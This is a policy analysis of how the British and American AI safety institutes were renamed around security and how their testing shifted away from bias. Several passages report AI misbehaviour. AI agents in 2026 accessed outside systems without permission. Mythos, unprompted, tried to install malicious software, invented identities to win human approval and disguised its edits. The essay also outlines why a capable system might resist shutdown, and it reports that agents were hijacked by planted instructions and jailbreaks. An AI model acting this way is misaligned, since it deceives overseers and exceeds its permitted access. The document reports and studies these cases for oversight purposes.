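The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones studied a similar process over decades of American policy and found that an issue's public image tends to change together with its "venue", the institution that handles it. In *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (1991), the proposal for their best-known book, they recall that Americans in 1955 expected nuclear power to be "too cheap to meter" and two decades later thought it dangerous and devious. As long as an issue looks technical, a small circle of officials and companies can manage it quietly. If its image worsens, other institutions get involved, and opponents can use them to damage the image further. In *Agenda Dynamics and Policy Subsystems* (1991), they call the possible end of this process "subsystem collapse", when interests that do not generally support the industry force their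 way into decisions.

Image and venue have changed together for AI as well. Britain's institute took a security name in 2025 and moved to the centre of government in 2026. But the two theories predict different effects when the public becomes alarmed. Baumgartner and Jones would expect more institutions to become involved and more critics to get a hearing, while the Copenhagen School would expect fewer people to decide, with less debate. Events in the United States fit both theories. Members of Congress are arguing over the US centre's budget, legal basis and parent department, so there are more places to raise concerns. But the administration has stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments, which leaves less evidence to support those concerns.

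### "Demonstrable risk" as a standard of evidence

The American centre must focus its national security evaluations on "demonstrable risks". The phrase can mean risks that somebody has already demonstrated or, more loosely, risks that somebody could demonstrate. Testing AI models for weapons risks makes sense only on the looser reading, since evaluators do not wait for an attack with an AI-designed pathogen before they test.

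On that reading, the standard is good. It excludes claims that no observation could support or undermine, scares based on a single anecdote, and a minister's private worries. It also protects developers, who can try to reproduce a finding and dispute it if they fail. Asking "what would we see if this were true?" is a fair way to choose which ideas to test when there isn't time to test them all.

Officials create problems when they move towards the stricter reading and ask for evidence of damage that has already happened. The House of Lords doubted the risk of extinction but would not rule out catastrophic risks, noting that early-warning indicators were lacking and that dangerous capabilities could spread quickly and uncontrollably. If no warning comes, officials who apply the stricter reading will recognise a risk only after it has caused harm.

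Harms that nobody measures are also unlikely to count as legitimate concerns under either reading. If nobody tests whether chatbots make millions of people lonelier, a body that requires demonstrated harm will find none, even if the harm is real.

How much evidence a concern needs before a test is worthwhile should depend on what is at stake. Suppose that a test costs c, that p is the probability that the risk is real, that L is the loss if it is, and that r is the share of this loss that a timely finding would prevent. The test is worth its cost when:

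p × r × L > c, or p > c ÷ (r × L)

Suppose a hypothetical test costs £100,000 and would prevent a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe. If the catastrophe would cost £10bn, the test is worthwhile when the probability is above 1 in 10,000. For a harm that would cost £10m, the probability has to be above 1 in 10. A larger possible loss therefore justifies testing at a lower probability, which is the idea behind the title of *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to critics of the attention paid to existential risk.

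This calculation has a weakness, because a large enough loss can justify testing for almost any imagined harm, and the probability of an event that has never happened is a guess. A sensible official would also ask for a plausible account of how the harm would occur and a result that would count against it. The calculation can also justify testing for smaller harms. A £10m harm needs a higher probability to justify a test than a catastrophe does, but a harm that is more likely than not to be real easily meets that threshold, and discrimination in hiring could well be one. Requiring "demonstrable" risk for every harm ignores both the size of the loss and the cost of testing.

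### How the agent incidents of 2026 affected officials

In several incidents in the summer of 2026, AI agents accessed external computer systems without permission, some of them while their developers were testing them. These incidents provided a kind of evidence that concerns about loss of control had lacked. People did not have to imagine a future superintelligence to see that a developer could fail to keep its own system within bounds.

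The clearest official response came from Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who also leads the task force President Trump set up in October 2026 to recommend how to oversee AI. MeriTalk (2026) reports that Clayton made incident reporting a central priority and cited one of the incidents as a reason to consider making reporting mandatory. This is a notable change, because the administration had until then relied on voluntary commitments.

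Clayton accepted the concern by treating it as a more familiar one. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said of systems that hack websites, rejecting the idea that an agent's autonomy excuses its developer. He wanted the developer to help the affected organisations, patch their systems and prevent it from happening again. These are the usual remedies for a faulty product or a computer intrusion. None of them requires an evaluation body to find out whether a model tries to evade oversight, which is what researchers who worry about loss of control most want to know.

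His approach gives developers a reason to prevent damage, whatever the cause, because they have to answer for it, and it doesn't require officials to settle a scientific dispute first. But a reporting rule takes effect only after something has gone wrong, and it works only if somebody notices. The victims of these incidents also had standing. A government department or company that finds an intruder in its systems knows where to report it, whereas an applicant ranked last by a biased model will probably never find out.

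It is too early to say how far official treatment has changed. Clayton made his remarks on television, his task force has until early February 2027 to report, and he also said that the government should avoid holding developers back. His remarks show that loss of control has become a respectable subject for a senior security official, but not that anyone has moved testers or money to it.

### Present harms against catastrophic ones

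Researchers were arguing about which dangers deserve attention well before these incidents. Those who stress present harms say that AI already spreads misinformation, invades privacy and treats people unfairly, and that talk of extinction distracts from these harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) collects their statements. The researcher Timnit Gebru sees the extinction story as a diversion by people who also invest heavily in AI companies. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch wants to focus on known problems. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* argued that doomsday talk encourages countries to race and lets a narrow group of technology executives dominate the debate.

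People who stress catastrophic risks reply that some losses are permanent. They fear that AI will help people make biological or chemical weapons, and that a very capable system could pursue goals that differ from ours. It is hard to specify exactly what we want from such a system, and nearly any goal gives it a reason to avoid being switched off. If a system much cleverer than its operators resisted being switched off, they might not get a second chance to correct its goals. People who hold this view therefore think it reckless to wait until these risks are as well evidenced as present harms.

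Swoboda and colleagues set out the distraction argument formally and find gaps in it. One premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment. Funding for generative AI did grow nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2bn, but they think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the money, which then increased the worry. More investment could also pay for work on both kinds of risk. One of the seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, so the paper is not a disinterested source, but its point about cause and effect is sound. Their examples also complicate the suspicion about motives. Nick Clegg used the distraction argument while he was an executive at Meta, so either position can suit a company.

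A third position is that the two sides are less opposed than they seem. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that today's social and political harms may magnify other threats to humanity. For example, a country whose citizens cannot agree on basic facts may cope badly with a pandemic. The paper proposes mechanisms but does not estimate how likely they are.

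The academic dispute is in one respect irrelevant to evaluation bodies. When British ministers dropped bias from the institute's remit, they kept fraud because criminals commit it, even though fraud is as much a present harm as discrimination. Neither side of the dispute had asked for harms to be divided that way.

### Do warnings of extinction distract people?

The psychological part of the distraction argument is testable. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants, run between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group read none. To keep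 the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines like those in the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were and how much they would matter.

The table gives the average effect of the existential-risk headlines. The adjusted p-value accounts for the number of hypotheses the researchers tested, and a value below 0.05 is usually considered statistically significant.

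| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
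| Likelihood of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people more worried about catastrophe and, if anything, slightly more likely to think AI could cause immediate harm. The only sign of distraction was a drop of 0.42 in the second experiment, which just missed the threshold and did not recur in the larger third experiment. In every group, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. In a University of Zurich summary, Gilardi concluded that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or.'"

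That is good evidence against a simple claim about individual minds, but much weaker evidence about institutions. A participant can raise two ratings at once, but a manager who spends a week on one test cannot spend it on another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same reservation, noting that the experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention. It also cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

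### What opinion and research reveal about official priorities

Hoes and Gilardi's participants worried most about the harms that British ministers removed from their institute's remit eight months after the last experiment. This suggests that a government can narrow a mandate even when public concern has not moved in the same direction. It does not show that ministers defied the public, because the participants came from an online panel, balanced for ideology and gender, and the results do not indicate which body they would trust to deal with each harm. Someone worried about discrimination, for example, might want the courts to handle it.

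Surveys of experts have a similar problem with definitions. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that 68% of machine-learning researchers thought AI safety should have higher priority, up from 47% in a 2016 survey. But the later survey defined safety broadly, as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at following their operators' intentions, and the paper acknowledges that the different definitions may explain the rise. Because the later definition covers so much, a minister could cite the 68% in support of almost any mandate.

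The research literature is another possible guide to what safety includes. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) screened 2,666 papers from two large databases of mainly peer-reviewed work, plus 117 found by following citations from 11 influential papers. It kept 383 and sorted them into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, meaning models that fail when their data are messy or unusual. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour and included the few papers that discuss existential risk directly. *AI Safety for Everyone* concludes that AI safety has always been broader than preventing extinction, and that a narrow definition shuts out researchers who work on safety for other reasons.

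Their review supports that conclusion, though its proportions call for some caution. They searched for papers with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and "robust" was bound to bring in many papers on noisy data. They did not search for "fairness", "bias" or "discrimination", so the review can't show how much research exists on those subjects. They acknowledge that it also leaves out most preprints and the online forums where much of the work on catastrophic risk appears. The search ended on 1 November 2023.

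Even a perfect count would show only what researchers chose to study, which governments may follow or ignore. To find out what officials prioritize, we have to look at their decisions about money, staff and tests, preferably in a body whose mandate changed while most of its people stayed.

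## How did Britain's institute change when "safety" became "security"?

Ministers changed the name of Britain's institute three times in 18 months, while Ian Hogarth stayed on as chair. It began in 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, with £100m to help the country adopt safe AI. That September, ministers renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce and told the UK Parliament that the new name acknowledged its role in evaluating systems that could threaten "public safety and global security". Security was one of its stated purposes before the word "safety" appeared in its name. In November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute and kept only its research and testing. Policy officials took over its other jobs, finding uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening the country's AI capabilities.

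### Who had a say in the early mandate

The prime minister's office had the most influence. Rishi Sunak announced both the taskforce and the institute, and Hogarth reported to both him and the technology secretary. The taskforce's director, Oliver Ilott, had previously led Sunak's domestic private office. Ministers presented the institute's founding document to Parliament, but Parliament did not have to approve it.

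The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) named seven initial members of its advisory board, three of whom held national security posts: the director of GCHQ (Britain's signals intelligence agency), a deputy national security adviser, and the government's chief scientific adviser for national security. The other four were the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, the entrepreneur Matt Clifford, and Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor chosen to speak about uses of AI "on the frontlines of society". None of the seven came from an equality body, a consumer group or a trade union.

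Developers had no seat among those seven, but they controlled access to their models and had promised the government that access. They also had some influence over the choice of tests. The AI Safety Institute (2024) reported that it had set the scope and priorities of its first agenda through "engagement across industry and academia".

That phrase leaves out civil society, although the founding document had promised partnerships with it. Civil society's clearest role came through the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that designs new ways to govern technology. Two of its founders, Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, joined the taskforce on secondment to develop "social evaluations" of models. The secondment let them write tests but gave them no formal say over how much time the institute would spend on those tests. By the end of October 2023, Hogarth (2023) described a network of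 11 partners "across biosecurity, cybersecurity and deceptive behaviour", with no mention of social harms.

### What the institute promised to test

*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding document from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), defines AI safety as understanding, preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether deliberate or accidental. It counts psychological, social and economic harms as well as physical ones. The department listed four priorities for early evaluations: malicious use, societal impacts, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control. Societal impacts included privacy, manipulation, trust in institutions, "biased outputs and reasoning" and "systemic discrimination". The department expected the list to grow with the institute.

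The document also defines AI security, which in 2023 meant protecting AI systems from attack, for example by thieves trying to steal a model. In 2025 ministers used the term mainly to mean protecting the country from people who use AI to cause harm. Under the 2023 definitions, finding out whether a chatbot could help somebody make a biological weapon was safety work.

The institute did test for bias before the Bletchley Park summit. Its researchers repeated an earlier study of image generators by Bianchi and colleagues, using the same prompts on newer and more varied models and taking the first 12 images from each. The newer models made better pictures but still reproduced stereotypes. When prompted for "a poor white person", some produced pictures of people who were mostly not white.

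The researchers also tested whether a language model's career advice changed with a teenager's sex or parents' occupations. They invented teenagers with different interests, hobbies and personalities, and had the model play a friend, as some existing apps do. When a teenager liked French and history and had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time and a historian 4% of the time. When the parents were less affluent, the figures were 13% and 74%.

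This was a single example that the institute chose to publish, and it presented its summit work as demonstrations rather than robust research. Even so, an 80-point gap is hard to attribute to chance unless the sample was tiny. The researchers picked career advice because a biased answer could affect how much a real user earns.

### How bias faded before the renaming

By the time the institute published these results, in February 2024, it was already moving away from studying bias. It described its work on societal impacts as studying how interacting with AI affects people and which tasks they use it for. It planned to focus next on "psychological and epistemic impacts", meaning effects on people's minds and beliefs. It also said its first agenda covered significant, plausible risks for which it could hire staff or find partners.

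Staffing may have contributed to the shift. In October 2023 the taskforce announced Rumman Chowdhury, a data scientist known for her work on algorithmic bias, as a research director. Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, reported that she and the institute would find other ways to collaborate, partly so she could continue other projects. He also announced that Chris Summerfield, a cognitive neuroscientist at Oxford, would lead the societal work. A cognitive neuroscientist might take more interest in persuasion than in discrimination, but Hogarth did not say that the institute chose him to change direction.

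The institute's first published round of model tests, in May 2024, covered cyber-attack, chemistry and biology, autonomy and safeguards, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*. It did not include societal impacts. *Our First Year*, a retrospective by Ilott and Jade Leung, who was by then the institute's chief technology officer, opens with the summit's warning of catastrophic harm and a forecast of more cyber-attacks. Discrimination stayed in the institute's mandate throughout this period, so the tests for it lapsed without any minister asking for that.

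### What ministers claimed and what critics feared

Peter Kyle announced the new name in Munich on 14 February 2025 and explained it to Parliament ten days later. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute "will not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech", which reads like a decision about its future work. But his written statement on the AI Security Institute, published the same day, said that its work "doesn't centre on" those subjects and that the new name reflected priorities the team had always had.

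Freedom of speech was an odd subject to exclude, because the founding document had never included it. Pairing it with bias made both look like political disputes that a scientific body should avoid, but the institute had already measured bias with a fairly simple experiment.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches how data and AI affect society, made the fullest objection. Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* quotes its associate director, Michael Birtwistle, who was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias from the AI Security Institute's scope. He accepted that national security was an essential duty and praised fast action on crime. But he feared that the government would not address a range of harms it had promised to tackle, and he could not tell whether it had another plan for them. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as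 Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, he pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that inaction could turn the public against the technology. In 2023 the government had said that the societal tests would build on the work of organisations including his.

Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, was more concerned about transparency. Its head of AI, Andrew Dudfield, told UKTN, a technology news site, that the change was "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". He argued that if the government stopped examining the data used to train models, the largest internet platforms would make the important decisions about it. The institute had at least considered this kind of work, since its founding document listed tools for finding bias in training data as a possible project.

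The department told UKTN that the institute's mandate was "now crystal clear" and that bias and freedom of speech "have never been priorities". It said the government remained committed to tackling bias by supporting regulators and "market innovation".

Kyle and Birtwistle both cited the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio led, but drew different conclusions. Kyle used it to argue that models might become dangerous even without a malicious user, while Birtwistle used it to show that AI systems amplify social and political biases. Each also claimed public support, but neither cited a survey. Kyle's use of the report shows how flexible "security" was, since he counted loss of control as a security risk but not discrimination, although neither needs an attacker.

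### How well the government's claims stand up

Ministers gave Parliament a document that listed biased outputs and discrimination under "Evaluation priorities", so the claim that bias was never a priority is wrong about the institute's mandate. The claim is closer to the truth about its practice, because nearly everything the institute published after February 2024 concerned other risks. Hogarth's remark that the institute's focus "from the start has been on security" also fits its advisers and partners better than its founding document.

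Kyle's promise that the work "won't change" was mostly right for people already testing for cyber-attacks and weapons. But in the same announcement he added a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, on crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. He also told the institute to take a leading role in testing open and closed models from any country. The bias tests had apparently already ended, so ministers removed only the institute's official reason to restart them.

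Britain renamed the institute in the same week that it and the United States refused to sign an international declaration on AI in Paris. The timing suggests that Kyle may have wanted to move closer to the Trump administration, but he did not give this as a reason. The British government said it had refused because the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not address harder questions about national security.

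### What the institute published before and after

The table below covers the institute's reports and web pages up to June 2026, and press accounts of later tests. "None listed" means no such work appears in these sources, though the institute may have done some confidentially.

| Type of risk | Before February 2025 | Since February 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber-attack | Comparison of models with experts on stages of an attack; model tests in 2024 | Tests of GPT-5.5 and Mythos; trend in the length of tasks that models complete | Grew |
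| Chemical and biological weapons | 101 microbiology questions; model tests in 2024 | Attempts to extract instructions for making weapons | Continued |
| Safeguards | Basic prompts broke them immediately | About six hours to get hacking tips from a new ChatGPT model | Continued |
| Loss of control | Demonstrations with outside partners | Unprompted deception by Mythos; report on oversight; research grants | Grew |
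| Fraud and child abuse images | None listed | New team, but no test listed | New team |
| Persuasion | A convincing fake social media persona | Research area on the institute's website, but no test listed | Kept under the label "human influence" |
| Emotional reliance | None listed | Research on use of AI for emotional support | New |
| Discrimination | Image stereotypes; career advice | None listed | Stopped |
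| Loss of work | Plan to study which tasks people use AI for | None listed | Moved to another body |

Work on cyber-attacks grew most visibly. The AI Security Institute reports that, in its cyber tests, the length of tasks leading models can complete on their own has been doubling every few months, and that this rate has increased. In April 2026 the institute was the only government organisation outside the United States with access to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had withheld from the public because of its hacking ability. The institute released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a *New York Times* feature in The Indian Express.

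A later test of Mythos combined cyber-attack with loss of control. According to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours of Advanced AI*, the model tried to install malicious software, invented identities to persuade people to approve its actions, and then rewrote files to make them look harmless. Nobody had told it to do these things, and the researchers stopped the exercise after about an hour. The institute said it had never before seen risks of autonomy and deception appear so clearly without explicit prompting. Testers often remove the restrictions found in public versions, so the test does not show how often ordinary users would see such behaviour. It still suggests that a body with a security mandate will study loss of control seriously. According to the AI Security Institute, it has also helped raise £27m for research on alignment, which aims to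 make AI systems behave as people intend, and the first grants went to 60 projects.

The institute has published less on criminal misuse, although Kyle made it the main addition of 2025. Work on child abuse images may be hard to publish for legal reasons, and police may want to keep fraud detection methods secret.

### Societal research that survived

The institute kept some of its work on societal harms. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute's *About* page listed research on "human influence", meaning how AI systems could be used to change people's views and reduce their autonomy. It also listed "societal resilience", which means helping society cope as critical sectors adopt AI. In February 2026 the institute announced a partnership with ElevenLabs, a voice AI company, on the security and societal implications of voice systems. A collaboration with Microsoft, announced in May, includes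 research on societal resilience. These announcements show what the institute studies, but not what it has found.

Persuasion research fit easily into the new mandate. The founding document had listed persuasion both among capabilities that malicious actors could exploit and among societal impacts. The research has an obvious security purpose because a fraudster or a hostile government could use a persuasive chatbot, though its results also matter to people who worry about honest companies with very persuasive products. Discrimination had appeared only under societal impacts, and nobody could easily defend it as a security subject when ministers narrowed the mandate.

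Emotional reliance fits this explanation less well, because a person can depend on a chatbot without anyone attacking them. Yet the institute took up the subject after the renaming. In December 2025, when the AI Security Institute published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, *The Guardian* reported research showing that a third of UK citizens had used AI for emotional support. This figure measures how common the practice is, but not how many people become unhealthily dependent or would have been worse off without a chatbot. Summerfield's presence may explain the work better than the mandate does, since the institute had promised to study psychological effects a year before its name changed.

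Birtwistle's fear that the institute might focus "exclusively" on a narrower set of risks was therefore too pessimistic about societal research as a whole, but it has so far proved justified on bias.

Ministers explicitly excluded work on discrimination, and the AI Security Institute has published no test for it since. This is stronger evidence that the work stopped than the seven examples of research areas the institute gave in June 2026. Those examples did not include bias, but they also left out chemical and biological weapons, which the institute certainly tests for.

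### More money and new leaders

By late 2026 the institute was much larger than the body that ran the bias tests. It had 23 technical researchers in early 2024 and more than 100 technical staff by June 2026. Out-Law News reports that the 2025 spending review pledged it £240m. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announces the further £120m for testing, research and technical standards, without giving the number of years it covers. Spread over three years, this would raise the current £66m annual budget by about 60%. A staff shortage might explain why the institute dropped bias in 2024, but this explanation has become less convincing as its resources have grown.

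The institute's leaders have come from the intelligence services and the prime minister's circle. Adam Beaumont, formerly GCHQ's chief AI officer, replaced Ilott as interim director in 2025. In August 2025 Leung also became the prime minister's AI adviser, splitting her time between the two jobs. A year later the government appointed Henry de Zoete as director and Nate Burnikell as chief strategy officer, and Beaumont returned to GCHQ, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026).

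Both appointees knew the institute's original mandate well. De Zoete had been Sunak's AI adviser and had led the institute's creation, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*. Burnikell had been head of safety in the 2023 taskforce. Since their return, the institute has so far not put discrimination back into its stated scope, and because it now reports to the Cabinet Office, they have little independence to do so.

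### Where the excluded subjects went

Kyle told Parliament that his department was dealing with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance. The challenge supported the development of technical and social solutions to discrimination. AI assurance means checking that organisations adopt AI safely and responsibly. Both could be useful, but neither could replace testing the most advanced models. Kyle's letter gave no budget for either programme and did not say that either would have access to models before release.

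The department responsible for both programmes no longer exists, and in July 2026 the government divided its work among three others. The Cabinet Office announced that the culture department would take over online safety, misinformation and disinformation. Its fact sheet did not mention bias in AI, the challenge or assurance. The Treasury's October plans included assurance as one of several purposes of a procurement scheme that will receive another £60m, but specified no funding for work on discrimination.

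Job loss fared better. In March 2026 the government announced an institute to monitor AI's effects on jobs and productivity, according to AJ Bell's *Reeves tells AI entrepreneurs to come to UK amid new institute*. The October plans gave this AI Economics Institute an additional £23m over three years. It will also study growth and living standards. A separate body makes sense because economists need data on employers and wages more than early access to a model.

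The culture department is now responsible for misinformation, but its new powers concern online safety rather than model testing. The security institute's research on persuasion may fill part of that testing gap, but it doesn't cover misleading answers to ordinary questions.

In the same period, Britain gained a second organisation working on biological threats, which the institute already tested for. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* describes an independent non-profit body with £100m of public money and up to £200m in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI will give it "trusted access to its most capable relevant models". The lab's first task is to improve disease detection and develop medical countermeasures, so it does not duplicate the institute's tests. But the agreement with OpenAI shows that the government could negotiate access to powerful models for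 another organisation.

No comparable body for discrimination has announced such access. A university could cheaply repeat the career-advice test on a publicly available model, and an equality regulator could act on the result. But neither could warn the developer of a problem before release, whereas the security institute can when it finds a flaw in a model's safeguards.

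## How did the American centre's purpose change under three names?

The US centre also began with a wider purpose than it has now. President Biden's administration announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, in the week of the Bletchley Park summit. By 2024 the institute said it covered a range of risks, including those to national security, public safety and individual rights. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it and gave it a new list of duties that omitted individual rights. Howard Lutnick, the American Commerce Secretary, presented the renaming as a break with the past, whereas British ministers had insisted that their renamed institute's work would stay the same. Much of the American testing nevertheless carried on as before.

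### The three mandates

The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* describes the new duties. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* covers the aims of the earlier institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, who wanted to reduce the risks of models and help people tell real content from AI-made content.

| Subject | AI Safety Institute, 2023–24 | CAISI, June 2025 |
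|---|---|---|
| Risks to evaluate | Risks to national security, public safety and individual rights | Risks to national security, especially "demonstrable" ones such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons |
| AI-made content | Watermarks and other ways to identify it | No duty |
| American developers | Voluntary testing agreements, first with OpenAI and Anthropic | Voluntary agreements; the centre is industry's "primary point of contact" in government |
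| Foreign AI systems | No separate duty | Compare them with American systems, track their adoption, and look for backdoors and "malign foreign influence" |
| Foreign governments | Work with allies towards a level playing field for companies | Oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology; ensure American dominance of international standards |

The centre's security role predates Lutnick. In October 2024 Biden signed a national security memorandum that made the institute the government's main contact for developers who volunteered models for testing. The memorandum also asked it to check whether models could help with cyber-attacks or with biological and chemical weapons. Lutnick kept that part of the mandate and cut most of the rest, leaving the centre to work largely on national security. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise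 of national security", although the institute did not regulate anyone.

Three of the six duties from 2025 are about America's position relative to other countries, and only one is mainly about finding dangerous capabilities in new models. Testers could cite several clauses to justify spending a week on a new Chinese model, but none to justify spending it on an American model that marks down job applicants from one ethnic group.

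In autumn 2026 NIST gave the centre its third name and kept these duties almost word for word. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), the agency's general page on AI, had its new title by 30 September, the day after Trump's order. For now the new term covers the same technologies as the old one. But Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* reports that Trump also told his administration to propose a federal definition of "super intelligence", on the argument that the old term no longer fits the leading systems. That definition could affect the centre's work much more than the new name. If it covered only the most powerful models, the centre's subject would no longer include a hiring tool built on an older, cheaper model.

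### What consortium members could decide

Outside organisations had a formal place in the institute almost from the start. In February 2024 NIST launched the institute's consortium with more than 200 companies, universities, civil society groups and other bodies. It has grown since. Members sign a research agreement with NIST and contribute expertise, data and methods to the consortium's working groups.

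NIST changed that agreement in March 2025, three months before the centre got its second name. *Wired* reported that NIST had removed the phrases "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" and asked members to prioritise reducing "ideological bias". In the earlier version, NIST had encouraged members to help find and fix discriminatory behaviour in models.

This episode is the best evidence that members never set priorities. NIST rewrote the purpose of the joint work and sent members the result. If members had controlled the agenda, the administration could not have removed fairness from it by issuing a new contract. Members kept some influence over methods, but a civil rights group's test for discrimination, even a good one, was no longer relevant because the clause on fairness was gone.

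In May 2026 NIST renamed the consortium too. NIST says the consortium will focus on AI innovation and adoption, with six task groups on measurement and evaluation. Companies that sell AI have an interest in adoption. A group that represents people harmed by AI may want some uses of it to stop, and will have less to do in a programme focused on adoption.

### Tests before and after the renaming

The tests changed less than the mandate. In late 2024 the institute and its British counterpart tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The published results covered biology, cyber-attacks, software development and, for Claude, safeguards. They included no test for discrimination, although individual rights were still part of the American institute's purpose. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* likewise concludes that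 the centre's core work stayed largely the same after Lutnick's announcement. The 2025 mandate therefore ended few, if any, existing tests of societal harms, but it made new ones harder to propose.

In NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from 5 May 2026, the centre claimed to have completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. It has published reports on only a few, so outsiders cannot check what the rest covered.

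The same announcement described the new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Developers often give the centre versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none, so testers can find out what a model can do even if the public version would refuse. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow tests in classified settings. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their 2024 agreements to fit Trump's AI Action Plan, so the centre now had access to unreleased models from all five companies.

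These terms suit security evaluations better than other tests. A tester who studies discrimination needs the version of a model that employers will use, with its safeguards and usual instructions in place, and gains little from testing in a classified setting.

A week later the announcement had disappeared. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reports that the page showed an error message and later redirected to the centre's home page. The Commerce Department and the White House did not explain why. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* later reported that White House officials had told the centre to remove the announcement while they finished an executive order on AI. Testing continued, according to two people who spoke to Transformer.

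### How the centre evaluates Chinese models

The centre has been more open about Chinese models. In September 2025 it published an evaluation comparing three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with models from OpenAI and Anthropic. It reported that AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. With a common jailbreak, which is wording meant to get around a model's safeguards, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

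The centre also tested political content and found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. This test measured misinformation as a form of foreign influence. The centre put the same questions to the American models, so it is able to measure how often they mislead users on other subjects. But an American chatbot that accidentally gives false medical advice has no foreign state behind it, so it falls outside the duty.

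A more recent example is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers an open-weight model released in June 2026. The table shows some of the assessment's capability results as percentages. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview are Anthropic's models, and GPT-5.5 is OpenAI's.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on known browser flaws (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | Not given | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
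| Hacking puzzles (CTF Archive) | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Fixing real software faults (SWE-bench Verified) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Advanced school mathematics (OTIS AIME 2025) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

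The centre concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. It matched the overall ability of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and the cyber-attack ability of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The centre combines its test results on a scale where a gap of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. If a model has an even chance of solving a task, a model 400 points above it would succeed about 91% of the time.

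The American models' lead varies greatly by test. GLM-5.2 is within two points of all three in mathematics, but GPT-5.5 leads it by 36 points on PortBench. The centre built PortBench and keeps it private, which prevents developers from training their models on the answers. But outsiders cannot check whether the tasks are fair, and this matters more when the tester has a duty to promote American dominance of AI standards. The centre did report some results that favoured GLM-5.2. For example, none of 31 publicly known attacks hijacked it when it worked as an agent, and it resisted hijacking better than the other open-weight models tested.

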